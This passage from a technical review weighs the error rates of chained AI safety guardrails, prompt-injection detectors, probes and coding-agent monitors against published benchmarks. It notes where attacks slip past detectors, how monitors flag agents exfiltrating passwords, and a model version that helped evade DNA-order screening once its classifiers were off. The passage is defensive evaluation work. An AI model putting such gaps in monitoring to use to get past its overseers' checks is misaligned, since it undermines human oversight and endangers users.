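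Choosing among 44 models on a sample is much like choosing among 44 threshold settings, so a chain tuned on known attacks could lose as much on new ones. But the size of the loss varies. Only three of seven other safety datasets met the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it still met its target in more than 90% of splits. An operator can check for such a loss by leaving one language, customer group or family of attacks at a time out of calibration and measuring the chain's errors on it.

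## Benchmarks of single guardrails

An operator without labelled traffic has to take each detector's error rates from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled items. Guardrail benchmarks usually combine harmful prompts or answers with ordinary harmless ones. Many also include harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

*Safety Reconstructed* compares twelve public guard models and a new one, LLaDA-Guard. Six of its seven datasets mix harmful and harmless items. The seventh, PHTest, has only harmless prompts with alarming wording. The table gives some of the results, with averages over the six mixed datasets. F1 combines precision and recall.

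| Guard model | Area under precision-recall curve | F1 at threshold 0.5 | PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 23.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 5.2% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.701 | 72.1% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.718 | 0.357 | 2.0% |

Qwen3Guard is the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but it flags nearly a fifth of the PHTest prompts. ShieldGemma flags very few of them, but its F1 is low because it misses many harmful items. Ordinary traffic contains fewer alarming prompts than PHTest, but even a small share can push false blocks over a strict limit. If 1% of harmless requests were like those in PHTest, Qwen3Guard's flags on them alone would produce a false-block rate of 0.2%.

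*Exstill* (2026) reports a larger comparison, on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks in six languages. The developers' own 4-billion-parameter guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The F1 scores in this comparison are optimistic because, for each benchmark, the developers counted "controversial" verdicts as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score. An operator has to choose one reading in advance.

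### F1, areas under curves and strict false-block rates

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Like precision, F1 depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector's loose setting catches 98% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones, while its strict setting catches 65% and blocks 0.1%.

| Setting | F1 if half the items are harmful | F1 if 0.1% are harmful |
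|---|---:|---:|
| Loose | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Strict | 0.79 | 0.49 |

On a balanced benchmark, the loose setting has the higher F1. In the running example, that setting would wrongly block 19,980 harmless requests a day instead of 999. Benchmarks still routinely report F1. *TRACE* (2026), for instance, compares 18 guard models by F1, precision and recall on prompts, reasoning traces and final answers.

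The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the base rate, but it averages recall over all false-block rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001 to it. A detector that caught nothing at false-block rates below 0.1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.999.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured recall at strict settings directly. It used about 24,000 test items to evaluate detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The first four rows of the table show detectors that the researchers trained from different base models, and the last two show earlier public detectors.

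| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% false blocks | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

Even with an AUC of 0.998, the best detector misses about a third of the attacks at a 0.1% false-block rate. The ranking of the detectors also changes with the false-block rate. PromptGuard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard and catches more attacks at 0.1%, but InjecGuard catches more at 1% and at 0.05%. The DeBERTa detector's detection rate drops to zero at 0.05% because no usable threshold gave it a false-block rate that low.

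Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure recall, and they say they should have used separate validation data. An operator may therefore not match these results.

### How far rates move at a fixed threshold

A detector's false-block rate can vary widely between kinds of harmless text. Two studies tested ProtectAI v2, a public prompt-injection detector, at its default threshold of 0.5. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran it on ordinary documents and on the outputs of software tools that AI agents use. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, ran it on harmless prompts about security and related subjects, and on reformatted versions of such prompts.

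| Harmless text | Share flagged | Study |
|---|---:|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| README files for software | 9.8% | Liu |
| Prompts that resemble attacks | 21.6% | Shire and Kim |
| Tool outputs from AgentDojo | 30.1% | Liu |
| Reformatted prompts that resemble attacks | 45.3% | Shire and Kim |
| Tool outputs from τ-bench | 66.9% | Liu |

AgentDojo and τ-bench are simulated environments for testing agents. The tool outputs that ProtectAI v2 flagged in these environments contained no instructions. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a banking tool's message "Password updated."

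Formatting explains some of these false flags. When Liu removed the markup from README files, PIGuard's false-flag rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. The detector Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. On τ-bench, it flagged 85.6% of harmless outputs under the label "other" but only 4.4% under the label "tool result". An operator who adds such a detector to a chain and sets the wrong label could therefore get a false-block rate nearly twenty times as high.

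False-flag rates are more consistent between similar kinds of text. Liu ranked fifteen detectors by their false-flag rates on AgentDojo and on τ-bench. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Testing detectors on one agent's tool outputs can therefore help an operator choose a detector for another agent, but testing them on emails is of little help in choosing one for either agent.

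A threshold set for a target false-flag rate on one benchmark may not give that rate on another. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven models that judge images and text, with thresholds set for a 5% false-flag rate on the training part of one benchmark, UnsafeBench. On new items from UnsafeBench, the average rate was 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on the scoring method. On a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, it was 16.2% to 17.4%.

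*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a larger, one-sided change for probes on two vision-language models. Thresholds set for 5% false flags on the VSCBench benchmark gave 1.7% to 13.6% on MSSBench, while thresholds set on MSSBench gave 55.0% to 79.5% on VSCBench. Resetting the thresholds on harmless items from the new benchmark brought the rate back to about 5%. The probes also ranked items much less accurately on the new benchmark, which moving a threshold cannot fix.

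A threshold that controls escalation can fail in the same way. In one experiment in *UniGuard* (2026), a guard model decided only the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to a person or a stronger model. The threshold was low enough for the model to decide at least 80% of cases in the development data. On three new benchmarks, it decided only 34% to 42%. An operator who had planned for 20% of cases to reach the second stage would have received about three times as many.

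### Whether scores behave as probabilities

An early study of guard models, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), gives the formula for the expected calibration error, which sorts N items into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

error = Σ (items in bin / N) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|.

Suppose a guard judges 60 items with an average confidence of 98% and gets 90% right, and judges 40 others with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. Its calibration error, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5, or 6.8 percentage points. In *Safety Reconstructed*, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error of the guards compared, 8.75 points, and Qwen3Guard had 13.84.

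A detector can have a low calibration error and still be useless for blocking. When the error is computed from the probability of harm, a detector that scored every item at the benchmark's base rate would have no calibration error, yet it could not tell harmful items from harmless ones. The measure also weights each bin by its number of items, so a group that makes up 0.1% of the test set can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error, even if the detector is confidently wrong about every item in it.

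When a detector is built by prompting a general model, the wording of the prompt can change its scores. Weng and colleagues asked each of their seven models the same safety question in 15 ways. Across these wordings, the score for a single item typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. With a typical prompt, the models' average confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than their accuracy. An operator who rewords a classifier's prompt should therefore set its threshold again.

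Labelled examples can correct the scores, but the correction may not carry over to other data. Weng and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model and fitted a correction on UnsafeBench. After correction, the average calibration error was 4.2 points on new items from UnsafeBench and 13.3 points on HoliSafe-Bench. A threshold set on the corrected scores for a false-flag rate of 5% gave a rate of 19.5% on HoliSafe-Bench.

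When a guardrail's scores are badly calibrated, there is no particular reason to use the customary threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails on 21,640 prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Gemma 3 27B, a general model prompted to act as a guard, gave nearly the same results at every threshold and tended to flag too much.

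The best threshold for F1 depends on how many test items are harmful, so this result does not show that 0.1 is a good threshold for a live service. About half of the items in two of the benchmark's three parts are harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic. But the result does show that a comparison at 0.5 can make a detector look worse than it is. On one dataset in *Safety Reconstructed*, ShieldGemma 2B had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.26 at a threshold of 0.5.

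Retraining can also move the best threshold. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa model five times, changing only the random seed. The thresholds with the highest F1 on validation data were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The error rates at these thresholds were similar, because most scores were close to 0 or 1 and few fell between the thresholds. But an operator who retrains a model cannot assume that the old threshold is still suitable.

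Scores that cluster near 0 and 1 are a particular problem for a chain with two cut-offs, because the second stage receives only the items that score between them. In one of the five training runs, Shire and Kim gave the DeBERTa detector 1,472 harmless prompts that resembled attacks. It scored 62.8% of them at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above. With GuardChain's default cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.65, the first stage would block at least 32.1% of these harmless prompts, and the second stage would receive at most 5.1%.

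Tasawong and colleagues saw similar overconfidence on prompts and answers that human annotators had found ambiguous. The guards they examined usually gave these items very high or very low scores, so an operator cannot rely on middling scores to identify the cases that need a second opinion.

### Whether rankings hold at strict rates

Liu compared the fifteen prompt-injection detectors on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold so that the detector falsely flagged 1% of the harmless items. The table shows the recall of six detectors at these thresholds.

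| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard had the highest recall on BIPIA but ranked thirteenth of fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen, the Kendall correlation between recall rankings was 0.01 for BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 for AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 for BIPIA and τ-bench. None of these correlations was statistically significant with so few detectors. The InjecGuard detector in the earlier table gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input that Liu tried, and Jacob and colleagues measured InjecGuard's recall at 20.4%. A chain designer could therefore use a recall of 2%, 20%, 53% or 95% at a 1% false-block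 rate for what seems to be one detector.

Training data explains much of PIGuard's success on BIPIA. Its developers trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from that benchmark. Liu tested it only on attacks that were missing from its training data, but BIPIA's creators produced these in the same way as the training attacks and placed them in the same kinds of document.

A comparison within τ-bench suggests that the form of the training examples matters more than the attack text. PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted there, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with new attacks. Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Its training data had no detectable overlap with them but included text with a similar structure.

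A chain designer should therefore choose detectors by their recall on items that resemble the service's own traffic. Even that recall may overstate how many attacks a detector will catch, because all the attacks in Liu's study came from fixed public collections, and an attacker who can adapt to a particular detector would get more attacks past it.

### Commercial guardrails

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms in early 2025. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing weaknesses in other companies' guardrails. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* does not name the platforms, which makes the results hard to check. The testers used the strictest settings and turned on all the relevant filters, so each row may describe several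 detectors working together.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | Malicious prompts blocked at input (of 123) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

Platform 3 blocked only two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but 125 more harmless ones. The difference in false blocks is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size depends on the choice of prompts. Of Platform 3's 131 false blocks, 95 were mathematics questions, so a service that receives few such questions could have a much lower false-block rate. Platform 1's false-block rate of 0.1% is imprecise, because one block in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The article's text gives 51 misses for Platform 1, but its table implies 58.

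The results for the output filters rest on even fewer cases, because the language model itself refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts when the input filters were off. Of the remaining 14 harmful answers, the output filters caught 9 on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3. That is too few answers to estimate the filters' recall reliably, and a model that refused less often would give them different answers to check.

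### A monitor for coding agents

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that read each step of a coding agent's work and raise an alarm if the agent starts doing something unauthorized, such as copying passwords to an outside server. GPT-4o and Claude 3 generated the test runs from 127 patterns of security incidents. The best monitor, a prompted language model (GPT-4.1-mini), caught 95.4% of 108 harmful runs and falsely flagged 5.6% of 108 clean ones.

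Felicia and colleagues calculated the precision of this monitor for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of harmful runs in their larger test set:

0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) = 0.60.

About 60% of the alarms would thus be correct. This is a projection from the smaller test set of 216 runs, where the false-flag rate of 5.6% comes from just six flagged clean runs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2.6% to 11.6%. Even if the recall were exact, precision could therefore range from 77% down to 42%. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, the same recall and false-flag rate would give a precision of 1.7%.

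The 5.6% false-flag rate applies to a complete run, which averages about 13 steps. If errors at different steps were independent, the rate per step would be about 0.45%. An operator whose chain blocks individual actions would greatly overestimate false blocks by applying the 5.6% rate to each action. Conversely, an operator could underestimate how many tasks are interrupted by using a rate for single items. On AgentDojo, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, which Liu calculated would interrupt 59.8% of harmless tasks.

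Recall can also include alarms that are correct only by accident. A monitor with 847 text patterns caught 86.1% of the harmful runs but flagged 77.8% of the clean ones. Only 23% of its alarms on harmful runs came at the first unauthorized step or within the next three, about what random timing would give. Most came earlier, while the agent was still doing legitimate work. For the language-model monitor, 89% of alarms on harmful runs came within those four steps.

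Felicia and colleagues also combined the two monitors in a chain. The text patterns classified the cases where their result was confident, and the language model classified the rest. The chain caught 75.9% of the harmful runs and falsely flagged 44.4% of the clean ones. It did worse on both measures than the language model alone because the first stage's confident mistakes were final.

### Labels, sample sizes and missing joint errors

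Wrong labels can make a low false-block rate look much higher. Suppose 0.5% of the items labelled harmless are actually harmful, and a detector catches 80% of them. These correct flags would add 0.4 percentage points to its measured false-block rate, so a detector with a true rate of 0.1% would appear to have a rate of 0.5%. When Shire and Kim checked 200 of their harmless prompts, one of them judged that three, or 1.5%, were not clearly harmless. Doubt about 1.5% of the labels hardly affects their finding that a detector with an F1 of 0.988 flagged 31% of the prompts from public collections, but it would make a rate of 0.1% impossible to measure.

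People can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Tasawong and colleagues labeled items "sensitive" when their annotators had no clear majority, as with some criticism of Thailand's royal family. They counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. A service that counted them differently would get different error rates from the same scores. Liu avoided this problem for harmless tool outputs by running the tools in an environment with no planted attacks.

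Most of these test sets are also too small for setting or checking thresholds at low false-block rates. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false blocks in Shire and Kim's set of 872 harmless prompts from public collections is less than one. At Liu's 1% setting on AgentDojo, the threshold depends on about six of 585 harmless outputs. *PVDetector* (2026) reports setting thresholds for at most 1% false flags with only 100 harmless queries. If the detector flags one of those 100 at the chosen threshold, the order-statistic rule gives a 74% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%.

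The most important gap for chains is that these benchmarks rarely report how often two detectors fail on the same item. Results broken down by type of attack give a partial answer. Liu divided the BIPIA attacks by their goal and found that PIGuard caught 93% of those that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and every other detector or prompted judge caught at most 20%. A chain of two from this last group that blocks when either one flags an item could therefore catch at most 40% of these attacks, even if the two never caught the same one.

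Results varied more for other kinds of attack. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that tried to change the answer to the user's own question, while a judge based on the language model Qwen caught 1%. On attacks using active malicious code, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge caught 61%. Together they would cover both kinds better than either alone, with a false-block rate between 1% and 2% on BIPIA's harmless items. Liu has published all the detectors' scores, so a chain designer can count their joint errors directly and try other thresholds.

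## Experiments on complete chains

A few studies have run a chain's stages both separately and together on the same test items. Some of these chains did better than their best stage and others did worse.

### A probe in front of Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built a chain with two cut-offs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, and the second is a prompted Gemini model.

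They set the probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ (w × error rate) / Σ w.

The weight w is 50 for false blocks on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false blocks on lookalikes (harmless security questions that resemble attacks). With one set of ordinary prompts and one set of attacks, the weighted error is (50F + 5M)/55, where F is the false-block rate and M is the miss rate. The best rule then blocks a prompt when its likelihood ratio is above 50/5, or 10. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, this cut-off is right when a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false block.

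At first, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1, which implies that a miss is only about 20 times as bad. They raised the weight because miss rates were extremely high. The table shows error rates on their nine test sets for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has no threshold to set, and for their chosen type of probe at both weights. The weights also affected which of 100 training runs they selected, so the two probe columns differ in more than the threshold.

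| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Probe, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *False-block rates* | | | |
| Ordinary prompts, short | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary prompts, very long | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Lookalikes, single prompts | 14.1% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Lookalikes, conversations | 19.7% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| *Miss rates* | | | |
| Attacks, short | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
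| Attacks, very long | 6.1% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacks, conversations | 13.5% | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 69.6% |

With the same threshold, the probe's miss rate ranged from 2.4% to 42.5%. The error rates of other probe designs varied more. A standard attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of very long ones. Another design wrongly flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An operator who set these thresholds using only short prompts would not have seen either failure.

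Some of the rates are imprecise because they are based on small counts. Every published rate for the lookalike conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so that set apparently contains only 61 conversations. The 1.2% false-block rate on long ordinary prompts comes from about 10 errors among 812 prompts.

### How the cascade can beat both of its parts

The probe and Gemini have different weaknesses. The probe misses fewer known jailbreaks, and Gemini misses fewer attacks rewritten as stories. A cascade can benefit from this if the probe's extreme scores are more reliable than Gemini's verdicts on the same prompts. Here is an invented example with six requests and cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75:

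| Probe score | Request | Language model alone | Cascade |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | harmless | pass | pass (probe decides) |
| 0.10 | harmless | block (wrong) | pass (probe decides) |
| 0.40 | harmful | block | block (language model decides) |
| 0.60 | harmless | pass | pass (language model decides) |
| 0.85 | harmful | pass (wrong) | block (probe decides) |
| 0.97 | harmful | block | block (probe decides) |

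The language model alone makes two errors. The probe alone makes at least one error at every threshold, because the harmless request at 0.60 scores higher than the harmful one at 0.40. The cascade makes none, and it runs the language model on only two of the six requests.

Kramár and colleagues describe an efficient way to find the two cut-offs. The method starts with every prompt going to the language model, then calculates how the total error changes if the probe passes the lowest-scoring prompt, the lowest two, and so on. It does the same for blocking the highest-scoring prompts. In the example, passing the lowest two requests removes an error, and passing a third adds one back. The choices at the two ends do not affect each other, so the method can take steps from either end, choosing those that add the least error per language-model call saved.

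This gives a set of separate operating points, and randomly mixing them can reach the costs in between, along the convex hull. The cascade with the lowest error needs no randomisation, because the lowest point of the hull is always at a corner. Kramár and colleagues see this as an advantage, since attackers then gain nothing by repeating a request.

The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and used Flash on less than 10% of prompts, though the paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. As a second stage, the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash at every cost, partly because it missed 16.0% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% for Flash.

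The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. If the probe had sent a random 8% of prompts to Flash, the expected error would have been 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%. To have a lower error than either one alone, the cascade had to send Flash the prompts on which Flash was better than the probe.

This improvement in accuracy is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues warn that most operating points have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, mainly because another 100 training runs could have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. They also chose the cascade's best point using the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. The cost saving is much more certain because it depends mostly on how rarely the chain calls the language model.

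### Choosing which items to escalate

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a similar chain for a different purpose, detecting conversations that could lead to significant harm, including ordinary requests for medical advice. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using artificial conversations written by GPT-4o. At a 1% false-flag rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They concluded that the probe could not block requests by itself but could work as a first filter, where a false flag only triggers another check.

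McKenzie and colleagues' chain ranks all conversations by probe score and sends a language model the k% closest to the median. It averages the two scores for those conversations and keeps the probe's score for the rest. For a given amount of computing, the chain did better than the probe or the language model alone. Adding a language model that was worse than the probe also helped, which they take as evidence that the two make different errors.

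The median rule suits the test sets because exactly half their conversations are high-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the two groups. The rule would work badly on traffic where only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, because the middle 10% of scores would belong almost entirely to harmless conversations and most difficult cases would score too high to be escalated. For such traffic, it would be better to centre the escalation band on the blocking threshold.

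Majhi and colleagues tested how the width of the band affects GuardChain. In the version they tested, a list of text patterns comes first, then LightGBM, a classifier based on word frequencies, and finally Mamba, a small neural network. Mamba receives a prompt only if LightGBM's score falls within the band, which extends a set margin on either side of 0.5. The table compares margins of 0.05 and 0.15.

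| Test set | F1, margin 0.05 | F1, margin 0.15 | Average time, 0.05 | Average time, 0.15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks from familiar sources | 0.911 | 0.912 | 32.3 ms | 33.1 ms |
| The same, with disguised spelling | 0.943 | 0.941 | 38.3 ms | 40.4 ms |
| Jailbreaks from new sources | 0.478 | 0.573 | 39.4 ms | 42.9 ms |
| Toxic comments | 0.773 | 0.797 | 58.6 ms | 74.5 ms |

The wider margin made almost no difference on familiar jailbreaks but raised recall on new ones from roughly 31% to 40%. The results for disguised spelling may be unreliable, because an appendix gives an F1 of only 0.43 for what appears to be the same test at a margin of 0.15.

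On toxic comments, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, not 0.5, so a margin of 0.15 around it covered every score from 0 to 0.30. The chain escalated 99.5% of the comments, so the first stage saved almost no computation. A margin of 0.05 would cover only scores from 0.10 to 0.20. The rise in F1 is hard to explain, since Mamba alone scored only 0.301 on this task. The paper may have mixed two versions of F1.

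A fixed margin in score units can therefore cover a small share of traffic for one detector and nearly all of it for another. An operator can avoid this by deciding what share of items the next stage can handle, then setting the cut-offs to send that share.

### A threshold sweep on legal questions

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) used a chain to screen questions about Chinese law, where harmless questions often mention crimes. A word-frequency classifier decides a case if it gives the more likely verdict a probability of at least θ. Otherwise, a larger neural network decides. At θ = 0.70, for example, the network receives every question to which the first classifier gives a probability of harm between 0.30 and 0.70.

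Chen proposes choosing θ to minimise the error rate plus an extra penalty for false blocks, with a limit on the average response time. The table shows the results of a sweep over 238 harmless questions and 397 violations. The miss counts follow from the published accuracy figures.

| θ | Sent to the network | Harmless questions blocked | Violations missed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0% | 6 | 12 |
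| 0.70 | 8.3% | 6 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 0 | 9 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1 | 6 |

At 0.80, the chain makes one fewer false block than the network alone but misses three more violations. These differences are too small to show which is better. At 0.70, the chain performs almost the same as the word-frequency classifier alone, which shows that a band can be too narrow to help.

Chen nevertheless chose 0.70 for live use, based on separate validation data. In a live test of 130 questions, the chain blocked none of the 48 harmless ones. The true false-block rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), so this result does not rule out the 2.5% found in the sweep.

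The live chain was also slower than sending every question directly to its second stage, the network. The word-frequency classifier took 38.9 milliseconds and the network 21.8, so the chain averaged 41.6 milliseconds even though it escalated only 7 of the 130 questions. It did reduce the load on the specialised chip that ran the network.

### First stages that make a chain worse

Majhi and colleagues also found that adding a stage can reduce accuracy. On 5,924 prompts from familiar sources, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968 and Mamba alone had 0.960. Putting the text patterns in front of LightGBM lowered F1 to 0.909, and adding Mamba at the end raised it only to 0.911.

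The patterns decided 18% of the prompts before they reached either classifier. The paper does not report how many of these decisions were wrong, but the chain's F1 allows an estimate. LightGBM alone caught 3,037 of 3,168 attacks and blocked 68 of 2,756 harmless prompts. If the chain with patterns and LightGBM caught the same number of attacks, its F1 of 0.909 means it blocked about 480 harmless prompts, which would raise the false-block rate from 2.5% to about 17%.

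Mamba could not correct these errors, because it received only 1.9% of the prompts. Text patterns caused the same problem in the chain of monitors for coding agents. An operator can check whether a stage causes this problem by removing it and measuring the chain again.

On jailbreaks from new sources, GuardChain's main problem was misses. F1 is a poor measure here, because 97% of the prompts are attacks and a detector that blocked everything would score 0.985. The counts are more informative:

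| Detectors in use | Attacks caught, of 3,196 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text patterns | 1 | 0 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 889 | 3 |
| Patterns, LightGBM and Mamba | 1,286 | 7 |
| Mamba alone | about 3,116 | about 42 |

The full chain caught 40% of the attacks, although its last stage, Mamba, would have caught 97.5% if it had received all of them. LightGBM gave most of the new attacks such low scores that they never reached Mamba. Majhi and colleagues count 2,307 of these confident errors, but the chain sent 397 of those attacks to Mamba, which caught them. The true number is therefore at most 1,910, or 60% of the attacks.

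Mamba's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. Majhi and colleagues used the same trained Mamba model in every test. If its training data included the familiar collection, it was trained on prompts from the sources that were new to LightGBM. Mamba also blocked 42% of the harmless prompts when used by itself, so most services could not replace the chain with Mamba alone.

### Two guardrails for AI agents

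LlamaFirewall blocks an agent's action if any of its scanners finds a problem, as *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) explains. Meta released it with the paper *LlamaFirewall* (2025) as a final layer of defence for agents that act on untrusted web pages and emails. Its scanners include PromptGuard 2, which looks for jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and AlignmentCheck, which checks the agent's goal by reading its reasoning.

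Meta tested these two scanners separately and together on AgentDojo. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the results:

| Guardrails | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the unprotected rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17.6% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 42.6% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 16.5% |
| Both | 1.75% | 9.9% |

The last column is the right one for the product rule, because the agent resisted most attacks without any guardrail. If the two scanners erred independently, 42.6% × 16.5%, or 7.0%, of the otherwise successful attacks would get past both, giving a success rate of 1.24%. The measured rate of 1.75% is 1.4 times as high, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between the scanners' misses. This calculation assumes that the same attacks would succeed each time the test was run without guardrails.

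The gap may be partly due to chance. In a test with 600 attacks, for example, it would mean about 7 successes instead of about 10. But the pair clearly did better than AlignmentCheck's 2.9%, the best result possible if the two scanners' misses had overlapped completely. Their misses may overlap so little because the scanners examine different evidence.

With both scanners on, the agents completed 42.7% of their legitimate tasks, a drop that The Daily Pac describes as modest. This figure cannot be converted into a false-block rate, because agents also fail tasks for other reasons and a single false block can ruin a long task.

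### Removing a layer

Turning off one layer of a working system can reveal a weakness that the other layers hide. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, describes such a test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received versions of OpenAI's model with different safeguards and, on one benchmark, asked them to help evade the screening that companies use to detect orders for dangerous DNA.

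| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---:|
| All biological safeguards removed | 0% |
| Early version, separate classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, separate classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models refused every request on this benchmark without help from the classifiers. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost lost this ability. Tests of the complete system could not have revealed the loss, because the classifiers blocked every request. SecureBio found it by testing with the classifiers off, and OpenAI then supplied a corrected version.

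Testing the whole chain is the best way to estimate its error rates, but it can hide the failure of a single layer. That layer still matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers or the company turns them off for trusted customers, and SecureBio raises both possibilities. Operators should therefore also test each layer separately, especially after updating the main model.

The refusal rates also don't distinguish full compliance from cases where the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. SecureBio notes that this substitution reduces the direct risk, but that the advice could still apply to a dangerous sequence.

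A benchmark of harmful requests does not measure false blocks either, so a system that refused everything would also score 100%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, in an earlier test on a mixture of prompts, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. Unlike the 100% figure alone, these two figures together describe an operating point.

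It can also be unclear which layer of a complete system produced a refusal. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), a study of AI agents in biotechnology, found that most refusals came from the provider's filters before the agent began to reason. Models that were able to reason showed potential to identify more real threats. A filter that stops a request early therefore also prevents the model from making a better-informed decision.

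### How often the independence prediction holds

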